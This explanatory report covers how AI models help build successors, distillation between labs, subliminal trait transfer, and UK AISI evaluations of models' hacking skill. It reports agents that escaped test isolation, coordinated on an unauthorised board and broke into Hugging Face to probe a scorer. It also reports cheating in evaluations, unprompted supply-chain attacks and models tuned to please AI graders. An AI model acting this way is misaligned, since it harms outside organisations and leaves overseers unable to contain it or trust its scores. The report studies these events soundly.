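A stronger model may not fix this by itself. In late November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user had in mind. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is negative. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI has more work to do to make the models nice to work with. If developers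 train models mainly on tasks that a computer can grade, the models' ability on those tasks could well stay ahead of their judgement.

Poor judgement also limits how much a company gains from running more agents. Suppose agents produce fifty research papers a week, and an expert needs a day to check whether one is sound. One expert can check five a week, so doubling the number of agents just adds fifty papers that nobody has time to read. If a program could score the results, the company could use all hundred. For now, agents can therefore speed up the parts of AI development where results can be measured reliably, such as making training faster or a kernel more efficient. Much of the work of building a successor is of that kind, so agents can make a difference to the next model before they become good scientists.

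## Distillation: training one model on another's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the answers of another model (the teacher) that already has a skill the developer wants the student to learn. This is cheaper than paying for the research and training needed to discover the skill.

Companies routinely distil their own models, usually to get a smaller version that costs less to run. They can also distil a competitor's model, even if the competitor has tried to block their access.

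### How the student learns

The developer first chooses prompts that call for the skill, such as several hundred thousand mathematics problems. The teacher answers each one, preferably showing its working, and the developer throws out answers that are wrong or hard to read. The student then trains on the rest. Given a prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For every token in every answer, training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's actual next token more likely.

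For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token. If the student gave it a probability of 0.9, that token adds only about 0.1 to the sum. If the student gave it 0.01, the token adds about 4.6, so the biggest corrections come where the student would have written something else. This is the same loss that developers use for ordinary fine-tuning on human examples. The method needs only the teacher's text, so anybody who can use the teacher can in principle distil it.

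Reinforcement learning gives the student much less to go on. The student has to write complete answers itself, and for each one it gets a score instead of a correction at every token. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a version in which the model answers each question 16 times and training compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (answer's score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

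Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. But if all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score for correctness, so the model can't learn from them which approach was better. A student that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all 16 times with probability 0.99^16, or about 85%. Distillation would give that student a correct worked solution straight away.

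### DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller copies

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with six smaller models made by distillation. DeepSeek made the smaller models by training open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning problems with answers from an intermediate version of R1, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions.

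DeepSeek also checked whether a student could have learned as much without a teacher. It took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and trained one copy on the examples and another by reinforcement learning alone. The percentages of problems solved were as follows, with R1 itself for comparison:

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
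| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy did better on every test and took less work to train. The reinforcement-learning run lasted more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step, so the model generated over five million answers. The distilled copy went through its 800,000 examples two or three times and generated no answers during training.

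Both copies started from the same parameters, so a better starting model can't explain the difference. DeepSeek tried only one reinforcement-learning recipe at this size, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also leaves out the cost of making the teacher. Assuming chips rent for $2 an hour, DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, cost $202,000, training R1 cost $82,000, and producing the examples cost $10,000. These figures exclude failed experiments and the pre-training of the large model behind both R1-Zero and R1. A company that can collect a teacher's answers avoids nearly all of these costs.

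A distilled model is also weaker than its teacher, at least at first. The one distilled from R1 scored below it on all four tests, and Guo and colleagues think that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But a company can use distillation to catch up cheaply and then do its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped reinforcement learning for its small models, although it expected this step to improve them substantially.

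R1 is also a well-documented case of a model helping to build its successor at the same company. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It was good at mathematics, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek had people and an older model, V3, rewrite R1-Zero's correct answers more clearly, then used thousands of them to begin R1's training. V3 also judged some of the later answers, and an even older model, V2.5, wrote programs that generated tests for coding problems.

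R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on competition mathematics (79.8% against 77.9%), but much higher on a test of following instructions (83.3% against 46.6%). It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the older models, because R1 also had more reinforcement learning and other new data.

R1's scores are no longer remarkable, but distillation has spread. A November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*). Chinese companies have written software to automate it and employ specialists to prepare the training material. The Chinese government encourages it as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories.

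### The accusations of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms of service forbid this use elsewhere. It counted over 16 million exchanges in total:

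| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, using software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

DeepSeek, the best-known of the three companies, therefore accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. Besides asking ordinary questions, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which let Claude serve as the scorer for another model's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude write versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those topics.

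Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still training the model that the campaign was meant to improve. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right that the traffic came from MiniMax, an improvement in Claude began to reach a competitor's next model within a day.

OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research. According to OpenAI, Chinese developers had moved on from copying models' reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine generated data, large-scale data cleaning and training on ranked answers. Google reported a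 campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

Computer Weekly also points out that the accusers trained their models on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. The magazine asked all three companies how their conduct differed from DeepSeek's and got no reply. It is fair to ask who has the right to complain, but the answer doesn't affect how much skill the copying transfers.

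### How much of the progress does copying explain?

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September 2026. Their joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

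In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman are less sure. They want the US to impose sanctions over distillation, but they call the amount of capability it transfers "unclear and disputed". Another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with the rest of a company's training data, and the resulting model isn't always better. They also think Chinese companies are capable of genuine advances of their own. One reader objected that an essay about so grave a threat should spend more than one sentence on the fact that nobody knows how large it is.

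Anthropic attributes 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its own small models. Those exchanges may have helped with particular skills, but there are too few of them to be a likely explanation for most of what a large DeepSeek model can do. Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about 16 times as many as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, which could make a considerable difference. These comparisons are rough because an exchange is not always a complete example, and a coding agent may need dozens of them to finish one task.

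A company could gain a lot from training on a comparatively small collection of answers, if it chose them well. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, or roughly 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which it pre-trained V3, yet training on them put the distilled Qwen model well ahead of its twin.

The government's warning also covers GPT, Gemini and Grok models, so it is based on more than Anthropic's records. But it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, even though R1 came out in January 2025, before either of those models. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, in which case the list doesn't explain the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

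Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek say that the company pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pre-training. They acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Their account covers only pre-training, while most of the accusations concern later stages of training, where a relatively small number of examples can have the most effect.

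China's progress has other possible explanations. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the Chinese companies as inventive and talented, and credits DeepSeek with getting unusually good results from few chips. It also stresses their dependence on American hardware. Measuring how much distillation adds would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, as DeepSeek did when R1 was the teacher. Only the accused companies have the data to do this.

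A competitor's model can also help more directly. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal software development. Anthropic's engineers get the same kind of help, and MiniMax would benefit from it even if it never trained on Claude's outputs.

### Warnings, sanctions and chips

The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April 2026, and American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Straits Times reports that the Americans said some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they were open to acting against real theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

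On 23 July Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to trade with. Wildeford and Bearman had recommended both measures in March. One of the laws they had in mind covers trade secrets, and they acknowledged that treating a model's answers as a trade secret would be a new interpretation.

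The September advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies that Anthropic had named, and said that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. It advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. Honest paying customers could also get worse answers if a company wrongly suspects them. Anthropic says it is working on similar measures that would not affect legitimate users.

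China responded to the American pressure by warning of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reported on 18 September in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. On 16 November the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

Distillation weakens those restrictions by letting a company reach a given level of skill with fewer chips. Anthropic, which has long supported the restrictions, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, because extracting answers on this scale and training a model on those answers also takes advanced chips. Both points are reasonable. Having fewer chips would slow a distiller, but probably less than it would slow a company that had to discover everything for itself.

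### Skills without the safeguards

A student model learns its teacher's refusals only if they are in the training examples. A company that collects answers to coding problems will find few refusals among them, so its student may learn to code like the teacher without learning to refuse the same requests. Many developers also run separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and distillation doesn't copy those programs to the student.

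Anthropic therefore warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, though their developers can add new ones. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on safety, using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and built a separate filter for its own service. In DeepSeek's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), R1 gave unsafe answers 4.3% of the time with the filter and 85.9% without it. People who download R1 don't get the filter, but they can set up their own.

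Open weights also make mistakes permanent. If Anthropic finds that people are using Claude for something dangerous, it can block the requests, close the accounts or withdraw the model. A developer can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded.

Restricting the teacher's answers gives only limited protection. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs can still make the open model better at hazardous tasks.

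Wildeford and Bearman describe how this also affects companies that do invest in safety. Several of them decide whether to release a model by asking how much risk it would add to what is already available. If a less guarded Chinese model can already do something dangerous, an American company can argue that its own model adds little risk, and release it with weaker protections than it otherwise would.

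How long this takes depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. 80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most Chinese companies release the weights of their best models, so this gap is a reasonable guide to how soon anyone can download a model about as capable as a leading closed one. The guide is imprecise because some strong Chinese models are closed and some open models come from elsewhere.

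An average over dozens of tests may also be wrong for hacking. 80,000 Hours expects China to match, within months, Claude Mythos, which it calls the first model to raise serious national security concerns. If cyber skills follow the general pattern, network defenders have about half a year to fix the weaknesses a leading model can find before attackers can run a similar model with nobody watching. The lag could be longer if Chinese developers put little effort into hacking. It could also be shorter, because Anthropic says they were copying skills in coding and in using tools over many steps, which are much of what hacking requires.

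### Traits that pass unnoticed

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to copy. Cloud and colleagues described an example in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues later repeated and analysed the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some cases, when asked to name its favourite animal, the student then chooses cats much more often than it did before training.

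Cloud's team called this subliminal learning. They found it in several OpenAI models and one of Alibaba's, but not when the teacher and student had different base models. This is probably because copies of the same model encode information in the same way. Changing the student's parameters to imitate the numbers the teacher produced can therefore also move it towards the teacher's other behaviours. In a different model, those numbers would not be linked to those behaviours.

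This condition makes the effect more relevant when a company trains new models on its own older ones than when it copies a competitor's. A Moonshot model trained on Claude's answers would probably not pick up Claude's hidden traits. But R1-Zero and R1 share a base model, and DeepSeek trained R1 partly on R1-Zero's answers. If a teacher model had a harmful trait, such as a tendency to cheat on tests, removing every visible sign of it from the training data might not stop a student with the same base model from picking it up.

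But Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. The earlier experiments on open-weight models had used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Instead of learning a full table of changes, LoRA learns two thin tables whose product is the same size as the full one. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million values, while LoRA with a "rank" (the width of the thin tables) of 8 trains 64,000. The transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, which differed from animal to animal, and it disappeared when the team fine-tuned all the parameters.

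The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Conversations with a Qwen model normally begin with a short instruction that gives the model's name and maker. With that instruction included in both training and testing, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the team removed the instruction only for the test, the figure dropped to 12.9%.

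These results suggest that subliminal learning is a minor danger for a company that fully retrains its models. But they come from small models and harmless preferences, and OpenAI doesn't say how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud's team saw the effect most reliably. A company that trains each model on the previous model's answers would be wise to test directly for inherited traits, since reading the data would not reveal them.

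### What gets lost when models learn from models

Training on generated text can also cause rare information to be lost. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model learns to include it at exactly that rate. If a developer trains the next model only on 1,000 documents written by the first, there is a 0.999^1000 chance, or about 37%, that none of them contains the fact. In that case, the next model can't learn it or pass it on. Over many generations, rare material drops out and the models' output becomes less varied, a process researchers call model collapse.

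Larger samples slow this loss. With 10,000 documents, the chance of losing that fact in one generation falls to about 0.005%, though rarer facts can still be lost. The usual reply to this worry is that developers can keep the original data. If every generation also trains on the real documents, the rare fact is always there to learn, even if generated text makes it a smaller share of the total. Extreme collapse requires each model to learn only from the one before, and no sensible developer would train a model that way.

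Checking the answers also helps. When DeepSeek kept only R1-Zero's correct solutions, it added information the model lacked about which of its attempts had worked.

Keeping real data in the mix is difficult because a developer first has to know which data is real. DeepSeek intended V3's pre-training data to contain no synthetic text, but the web pages it collected still included many answers from OpenAI's models. Text saved before chatbots became common avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover anything that has happened since.

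## Cyberattack skill from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra

Better AI models have also been more dangerous in cyberattack, though a better model isn't necessarily a more dangerous one. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, got halfway, on average, through a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took over a much better protected network in every run it finished. Both results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023.

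### Why a better programmer makes a better hacker

A security vulnerability is a mistake that lets somebody do something the software should prevent. Suppose a shop's website should show customers only their own orders, but one page doesn't check whose orders it is showing. To find the mistake, a person has to read the code and compare what it does with what its author intended, which is also how programmers find ordinary bugs. Finding it lets a programmer add the missing check or an attacker read other people's orders. Training a model to debug therefore teaches it much of what it needs to attack software.

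Hacking also gives clear feedback, because an attempt to break in usually either works or fails. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that giving agents more computing power seems to help most where they can check their own work, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. On a healthcare test, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation of how Claude Mythos Preview learned to hack. Rathod (2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do so, and quotes the company's description of the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. That is harder to believe, because fixing security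 bugs is an ordinary part of programming and a large collection of coding exercises would probably include some.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check either version. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap" on many benchmarks, and the model's scores outside hacking should have risen much less if Anthropic had mainly taught it to hack. If the explanation is right, a developer can't avoid producing a model that is good at hacking just by leaving hacking out of the training. The developer has to train the model to refuse, or restrict who can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

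### The 32-step attack

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests a particular skill, but a real attack combines many. So AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

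Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts.

In May AISI published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 had now finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the 32-step attack.

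With only ten attempts, results as far apart as 3 and 6 would come up by chance roughly three times in ten if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The success at Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The progress from Opus 4.6 to the summer's models is too large and consistent to be luck.

A small gain in reliability can also produce a large gain in completed attacks. Suppose a model has the same probability *q* of getting through each step, and one failure ends the attempt. Then

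chance of completing the attack = *q*³²

A 30% completion rate requires a *q* of about 96.3%, and a 60% rate about 98.4%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would double the number of successful attacks. This is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again. But it shows how a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes at everything could suddenly look much more dangerous.

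The network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How quickly the skill is growing

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software, but uses an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the older one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell in May whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off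 jump.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a somewhat slower rate in a separate study with ten security professionals, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When AISI applied its own method to METR's data on software tasks, it got 4.2 months. The similar rates are consistent with hacking improving along with programming in general, though skills with different causes could also happen to grow at similar speeds.

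AISI's estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each model gets. To keep models comparable, AISI normally stops them after 2.5 million tokens per task. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the higher limit, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper than under the lower one. If the trend behind the 4.7-month doubling time steepened by that much, the horizon would double about every three months.

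AISI is also running out of hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the lower limit. The tasks therefore can't measure how much further its abilities extend. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, so the horizons are approximate even where the tasks are hard enough.

### A better protected network

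AISI spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with up-to-date protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's only instruction to the model was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

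On 1 December AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports. An unrelated technical problem had cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The typical cost also fell sharply between the two Astra models:

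| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed here even though it could nearly complete The Last Ones. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulations. This is a kind of research, but with a fixed goal and a clear sign of success. Agents have also done best at AI research under those conditions.

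The models succeeded partly because AISI made an error in setting up the network, which gave them more access at the start than intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' built-in protections. The network ran automated security software, but nobody was watching for an attack or responding to one. It had no real users, cloud services or old, neglected systems, any of which could make a real network harder or easier to break into.

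The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The same models might do better with a larger budget or a person guiding the agent.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. Many of those networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

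*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, suggests that the model may be weak at evading detection. Astra's success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was 52%, against Sol's 51%. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's simulations had no defenders to evade, so they could show a large improvement even if evasion had not improved.

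### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's ratings of its models' cybersecurity risk rose two levels in seven months. Its *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High, which it described as a precaution.

OpenAI says a model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

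On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, still unreleased, had reached this level. By the start of September, OpenAI had decided that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the model came out, calls Astra the company's first Critical model and says OpenAI significantly strengthened the protections against harmful use.

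Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. This test gives a model known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, along with the patches that fixed them. But OpenAI warns that Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and recalled a different known one. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new questions may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Memory is less of a concern for Zero Energy, because AISI built the network itself and did not plan a route through it.

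Thezvi reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. So by OpenAI's ratings, a model can be extremely dangerous in an attacker's hands without being especially good at helping build its successor.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and data. No human attacker had told them to. The agents were taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking skill and were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR, which published an independent investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

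METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Exploiting a scorer is usually just a nuisance for researchers, but these agents were skilled enough to break into another company in the process. No malicious users were involved, so banning them would not have prevented the break-in.

AISI had similar trouble in its own tests. It reported on its blog that agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. In July, it also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to be careful with the scores.

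In September, AISI used simulations to test whether Astra would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The increase does not necessarily mean that Astra was more inclined to attack, because a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts.

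People are also deliberately using AI for attacks. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These reports show that the danger isn't confined to simulations, but not how much the attackers gained from having a newer model.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The same skills help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. By 22 May the organisations had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that 6,202 of these were in open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers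 often maintain.

Finding a flaw improves security only once someone fixes it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to open-source maintainers by that date and had confirmed patches for 97, or about 6%. Of the 530 most serious, 75, or 14%, had confirmed patches, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

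The Alliance also calculates that maintainers had patched less than 1% of everything Glasswing found. That estimate is too low, because it compares the 97 patches, which are only for open-source software, with a total that includes flaws in the partners' own products. The figures also date from the project's second month. Still, Anthropic itself says that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws. This is another example of Amdahl's law, because AI has sped up the search and the human work that follows now takes up most of the time.

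Some security specialists doubt that the ten thousand findings are as serious as they sound. VulnCheck, a security company, points out that Claude assigned the severity ratings, and describes one set of findings containing three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds something "fishy" about the data, objects that Anthropic won't release the details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. That is compatible with AISI's April results, which measured whether a model could complete an attack, because other models might find just as many flaws in code and still fail partway through an attack on a network.

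The backlog matters more because defenders won't have the best models to themselves for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, and Haigh expects them to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027.

### Did earlier models cause the improvement?

AISI ran successive generations of models on the same simulated networks, and the later ones got further, which is strong evidence that newer models are better at cyberattacks. But AISI tests finished models, so its results can't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from earlier models writing code or running experiments, and how much came from people's work.

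Direct evidence would require a comparison, such as training two versions of a model, with and without a method that an earlier model developed, and running both through The Last Ones. None of the evaluations by AISI, Irregular or OpenAI described here makes such a comparison. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill to better coding, reasoning and autonomy, but that doesn't show how much earlier Claude models contributed to those improvements.

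Hacking skill plausibly comes from general improvement, and AI help plausibly speeds up general improvement. If both are true, AI help should indirectly speed up hacking skill too. The effect could be large. If the cyber time horizon doubles every four months, and progress would be 1.6 times slower without recent AI help, as METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic implies, then the doubling time without that help would be 6.4 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 3.7-fold instead of 8-fold. But METR's estimate is for one company's general progress, and nobody has shown that it applies to hacking.

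Other causes could also explain much of the gain. Developers have spent more on training, and models now get more out of the computing power they use during an attack. AISI's trend begins in late 2024, when Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. METR thinks that causes other than AI help probably played a large role in Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025, when the company was presumably developing Mythos Preview. It is therefore more plausible that earlier models contributed substantially to the systems finished later in 2026 than to the model that first completed AISI's 32-step attack.

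## Biology: model gains and what novices could do in a laboratory

An AI model can carry out an entire cyberattack itself because its tools and target are both software, but in biology somebody still has to do the laboratory work by hand. AI models now outscore experts on written tests about laboratory work, but the largest trial to test whether they help beginners in a real laboratory found no significant improvement. That trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

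Answering an expert's question is the easiest part for a model. A beginner whose experiment has failed can describe what happened, and the model can suggest a likely cause. Planning is harder, because the model has to choose the right steps and supplies, and one early mistake can ruin all the later steps. The beginner then has to carry out the plan, which takes steady hands, clean working habits and the ability to notice when something looks wrong. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, and people mostly learn it by practising or by watching others.

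A novice with good advice also needs a laboratory and materials. A biological experiment may take days to fail, whereas a hacking agent can try again within seconds, so the novice gets far fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

### Higher scores on the same written tests

SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, has a 322-question test on practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that the best model's score rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025, and that OpenAI's o3 reached 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the experts. In April 2026 SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken it.

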